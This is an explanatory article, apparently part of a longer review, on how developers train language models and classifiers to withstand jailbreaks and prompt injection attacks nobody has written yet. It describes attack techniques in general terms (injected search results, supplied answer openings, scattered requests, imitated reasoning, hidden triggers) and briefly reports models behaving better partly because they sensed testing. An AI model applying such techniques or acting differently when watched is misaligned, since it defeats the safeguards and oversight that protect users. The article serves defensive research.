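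The study measured how toxic the models' text was, but no one searched for a language in which the training had failed. If safety training protected a model completely in 19 of 20 languages and not at all in the last, attacks would succeed 5% of the time on average across the languages. That would look like excellent transfer, but an attacker who tried all 20 languages would succeed every time.

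## What extends protection to attacks nobody has written yet?

Developers can't collect attacks that don't exist yet, so they need something other than more examples of the same kind to protect against them. They have tried having models write attacks, repairing weaknesses as soon as someone finds them, changing the network's internal numbers, and training on written rules. Most of these methods still use human-written attacks as a starting point or as a test.

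### Having models write the attacks

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had one language model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and used a classifier to detect offensive replies. They found tens of thousands of such replies. A developer can train a model on these failures just as on those that people find.

WildTeaming, a method from 2024, makes more use of human attackers. Its developers searched records of real conversations with chatbots and found about 5,700 groups of similar tactics. A language model then combined several tactics in each new attack, so the attacks still consisted of tactics that somebody had already used. The resulting training set of 262,000 examples also included harmless requests that resembled attacks, to limit over-refusal.

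Developers now commonly train agents against prompt injection using attacks found by automated red teaming. *PIPETTE* (2026) explains that people can't write enough of these attacks by hand. The main weakness of automated attackers is repetition. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that an attacker can achieve a high success rate by reusing one trick across every task, but training on those attacks teaches the defender to recognise only one pattern.

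If one automated attacker succeeds in 90 of 100 tasks with a single trick, and another succeeds in 60 with 15 different tricks, the second probably provides better training data. Some recent methods encourage attackers to vary their wording, but two attacks with few words in common can still rely on the same trick.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

Reinforcement learning lets an automated attacker improve with practice. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained against Atlas, a browser whose agent can read pages, click and type for its user. The attacker tested each draft attack in a simulation, read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see, and revised the draft. It found kinds of attack that had appeared neither in OpenAI's human red-team campaign nor in outside reports.

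By December 2025, OpenAI had trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company can also feed in techniques it sees real attackers use, so people still supply some of the starting points. OpenAI published no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped.

OpenAI gave much more detail in 2026 about GPT-Red, the attacker it used to train GPT-5.6. As *GPT-Red* describes it, each round of training has five steps:

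1. The system selects a task for an agent, a defending model and a harmful goal, such as stealing private data.
2. GPT-Red edits one thing that the defender will read, such as a search result. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break these limits, and such attacks earn no reward.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves the harmful goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
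5. Training updates both models.

The defender must also complete its task, so it can't do well just by stopping whenever something looks suspicious. This limits one form of over-refusal.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore used many defenders with different strengths, so that GPT-Red had to look for each one's weaknesses. In a smaller experiment, defenders that trained against an attacker that was also learning improved faster and were more robust on held-out tests than defenders that trained against attackers that never learned. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, which made it the largest safety training run documented by then.

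OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held several datasets and one entire field, the work of coding agents, out of training to use as tests. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every test and 89% in the best case, but many attacks still worked in some tests.

GPT-5.6 also withstood every attack in a set that people had written for a 2025 competition. But those people had never faced GPT-5.6, so they couldn't adapt their attacks to it. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 on tasks from the same competition, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-Red could adapt, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so a different attacker might succeed more often. OpenAI acknowledges that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. GPT-Red also had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks.

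Other researchers have used the same technique to test existing defences. *PISmith* (2026) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and used it to test eight defences against prompt injection. It found that even the best defences could not both stay useful on ordinary tasks and resist an attacker that adapted to them.

### Repairing a weakness after the first attack

*Rapid Response*, from 2024, assumes that some new attacks will succeed. The developer watches for a successful attack, has a language model write many variants of it, and uses them to retrain a safety classifier that screens users' messages. In practice, the first example would often come from a person, for instance through a bug bounty. In the experiment, however, software generated the attacks using six known methods.

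The researchers gave the classifier one example of each attack method that worked. A language model then made 1,000 attempts per method to write a similar attack with a different harmful request. The researchers tested the classifier on new attacks of the same kinds and on attacks whose method they had altered, for instance by switching to a different code.

The repair cut the success rate of familiar attack methods by 99.6% on average, and of altered ones by 93.6%. Across the two tests combined, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the classifier trained without the generated variants, and about 1.3% of the time when it trained on the full set.

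The type of repair mattered too. The researchers also tried filters that look for particular patterns in the text. These worked well against familiar attack methods after one example, but lost much more of their effect when the method changed.

Retraining the classifier barely increased refusals of harmless messages. The increase may be slightly larger for messages from other sources, because the harmless messages in training and testing came from the same collection.

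The altered attacks were still closely related to the six original methods, so the experiment can't show that a repair protects against a completely new attack. The developer expects to repair the next weakness too, so speed matters more for this approach than for other defences. If someone finds a new method every 30 days and each repair takes three days, the system is vulnerable 10% of the time. *Rapid Response* describes the approach as better suited to harms that require many answers over a long period than to harms a single answer could cause. It also warns that attackers who know how the repairs work might design attacks to exploit them.

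OpenAI also calls its work on Atlas a rapid response loop, in which the automated attacker is meant to find the first example of an attack before an outsider does.

### Disturbing the network's internal numbers

Latent adversarial training doesn't need attack texts at all. A network processes an input in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. Call the first layers f and the remaining ones g. For inputs x with correct outputs y, Casper and colleagues train the network to solve this problem:

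Training adjusts the parameters to minimise the sum, over all examples, of the largest value of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) for disturbances δ no larger than ε.

An algorithm searches for the disturbance to the network's inner layers that does the most damage, and training adjusts the network so that it gives the right output anyway. Nobody has to find an input that would cause the same failure. Casper and colleagues reason that the inner layers represent inputs in a more compact and abstract form, so failures that are hard to reach through the input may be easier to reach there. But some disturbances match no possible input, so the network may also learn to resist failures that could never occur.

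The method worked well on images. In the experiment described earlier, training on one family of attacks made most versions of an image classifier more vulnerable to 18 other kinds. Casper and colleagues scored each method by its best combinations of accuracy on ordinary and attacked images. Disturbing an inner layer improved this score by 68% more than disturbing the image did.

On text, disturbing the network had an advantage of only 1.1% over making small changes to the numbers that represent the input words. The researchers trained a classifier on the Redwood team's examples of injuries in stories, then tested it on that project's human-written attacks, which they had kept out of training. They did not include a classifier trained on human attacks in the comparison, so the experiment can't show whether disturbing the network protects better than collecting attacks from people. They also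 chose the layer to disturb partly by how well the resulting models resisted attacks, which may have favoured the method.

Latent training can also backfire. When the researchers planted hidden triggers in a language model, some versions of both latent and ordinary adversarial training made the model more likely to respond to them. Similarly, in *Sleeper Agents*, training on attacks sometimes left the real trigger in place. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version that aims the disturbances at particular harmful behaviours rather than any error.

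### Breaking off a harmful answer

Many different attacks can lead to the same harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to train models so that a harmful answer would break down after it had begun, whatever attack had produced it.

The training data consist of harmful answers and ordinary conversations. For any text, let h_old be the original model's internal numbers and h_new those of the model in training. The loss is

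c₁ × max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) on harmful answers + c₂ × ‖h_new − h_old‖ on ordinary conversations.

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The first term turns the numbers for harmful answers away from their original direction, so that the later layers can't use them to continue the answer. The second term measures the distance between the old and new numbers and keeps ordinary conversations much as they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

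This method needs examples of harmful answers but not of attacks. One of the models, Llama 3, already refused most harmful requests, so the researchers trained it on the harmful answers without the requests. They did use some stored attacks to choose the training settings.

The table shows how often several attacks succeeded against Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model. The middle column shows results for a related model that other researchers had trained against one automated attack, which adds computer-optimised text to a request. The last row shows scores on a general conversation test, where higher is better.

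| Test | Ordinary safety training | Trained against one attack | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% |
| Computer-optimised text | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Attacks that another model refined (PAIR) | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Translated requests | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% |
| Start of a harmful answer supplied | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |
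| Conversation score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

The model trained against computer-optimised text resisted that attack best, but attacks by another model could still break it more than half the time. Circuit breakers protected much more evenly across attacks and barely affected the conversation score. They were particularly effective when the attacker supplied the start of the answer, where ordinary safety training is weak. With Llama 3, they cut the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%, and none of the human-written jailbreaks worked.

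The effect on over-refusal is harder to judge. Zou and colleagues included the harmless questions from XSTest among the ordinary conversations in their training data, so XSTest is not an independent test of these models.

The protection did not last against attackers who studied the defence. According to *Rapid Response*, attackers publicly broke it within hours of its release. In the 2025 evaluation of 12 defences, an automated attacker also succeeded every time. This may be because the method covers only harmful answers that the network represents in a similar way to those in the training data. An attacker may be able to get the same information in a form that the network represents differently.

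### Teaching the rules

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains a reasoning model on the text of OpenAI's safety policies. A reasoning model works through a problem in words before it answers, and the training teaches it to recall the relevant rule at that stage and consider whether the request breaks it. In principle, a rule against helping with weapons covers every wording of a request for that help, including wordings nobody has tried. OpenAI reported that the method made models more resistant to jailbreaks and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

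The model still needs harmful requests to train on. *GPT-Red* cites deliberative alignment as an example of training that rewards a model for resisting attacks from people, other models or real users. It warns that these collections of attacks are small enough for a model to overfit to them. A rule also doesn't help if the model fails to recognise that a disguised request falls under it.

When a model reasons, attackers can also imitate its reasoning. GPT-Red discovered attacks that do this, and models sometimes followed the planted instructions as if they had generated them. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had trained to rank instructions by who gave them, resisted only 5.2% of these attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% after training on attacks from GPT-Red, although the two models differ in other ways. This suggests that a model trained to follow rules may still need examples of new attacks.

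In 2025, Schoen and colleagues used deliberative alignment to discourage covert actions by models. The models behaved better, but partly because they were more aware of being tested.

### Building a classifier from rules

Developers can also use written rules to generate training data for a separate classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which Anthropic calls a constitution. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model wrote requests and answers of both kinds, and the researchers then translated, reworded and disguised them to add variety.

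They also gave a model descriptions of known jailbreak methods and had it write new attacks. Human attackers supplied many of the methods, while the rules determined the subjects. If a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new data without first collecting attacks about it.

The system used two classifiers. One screened the user's message, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and could earn up to $15,000. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody found a single method that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all ten questions.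 But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a public product.

Simon Willison, a software developer, criticised the choice of goal, arguing that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Nine of the 113 reports from the test used such methods, getting answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than six questions. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggested, because attackers had learned to satisfy the automatic grader with wordy replies.

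An improved version of the classifiers blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts that used methods and disguises absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. The researchers had also used their collection of attacks to set the classifiers' cut-offs, which may have raised the block rate slightly. The improved version increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

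In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model on a public website for a week and challenged visitors to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, but by the end of the week four participants had passed all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

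The task was easier than a real attack in two ways. The site told people immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have fixed them.

### Cheaper classifiers in 2026

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the pair of classifiers. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a longer text, or have the model disguise its answer. These attacks also made the model less capable. On a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with another. But the difference between the two suggested that attackers could find methods that reduced the model's capabilities less.

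Cunningham and colleagues responded with the classifier described earlier, which judges a reply together with the conversation. It needed more compute, so they added a first classifier that needs less and selects which exchanges to pass on. In the final version, this first stage is a probe, a simple formula that uses the internal numbers Claude has already computed while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

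The table compares the four systems. A serious failure is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. The last column shows cost relative to the oldest system's classifiers, which are set at 100.

| System | Red-team attempts | Serious failures | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
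| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Cost clearly fell, but it is less certain that protection improved. At the oldest system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average. If the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing no more than one would be e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7), or about 12%. The newest system could therefore be no safer than the oldest and still have produced this result.

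Failure to find a universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence of protection than it seems. The bounty programme found none for the newest system in about 1,700 hours. It had found none for the earlier two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme found one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusal rate, from 0.38% for the 2025 version to 0.05% for the newest system. But Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their comparison, and it refused only 0.073%, so the drop from that system was about a third. The low rate also applies to a narrow set of dangers. Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers partly on cyberattacks, and they diverted roughly 5% of ordinary requests.

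Human attacks remained important for testing these systems. The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose attacks they had never used for training, and only about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best version. This is good evidence that the protection extends to other people's attacks, although these red teamers had not been trying to beat the probe.

### Independent tests of finished systems

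The methods in this section were tested on different models, subjects and attacks, so their success rates don't show which works best. Tests of finished systems compare products under the same conditions, but can't separate the effects of the methods inside each one.

More capable models are not automatically much harder to break. Davies reported in a December 2025 talk that capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. He attributed the improvements in resistance to engineering effort. He also reported that models whose parameters anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

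Strong closed systems can still be broken too. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among the four models FAR.AI compared in July 2026. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a lower limit only for the attacks FAR.AI tried, and a better method might cost less.
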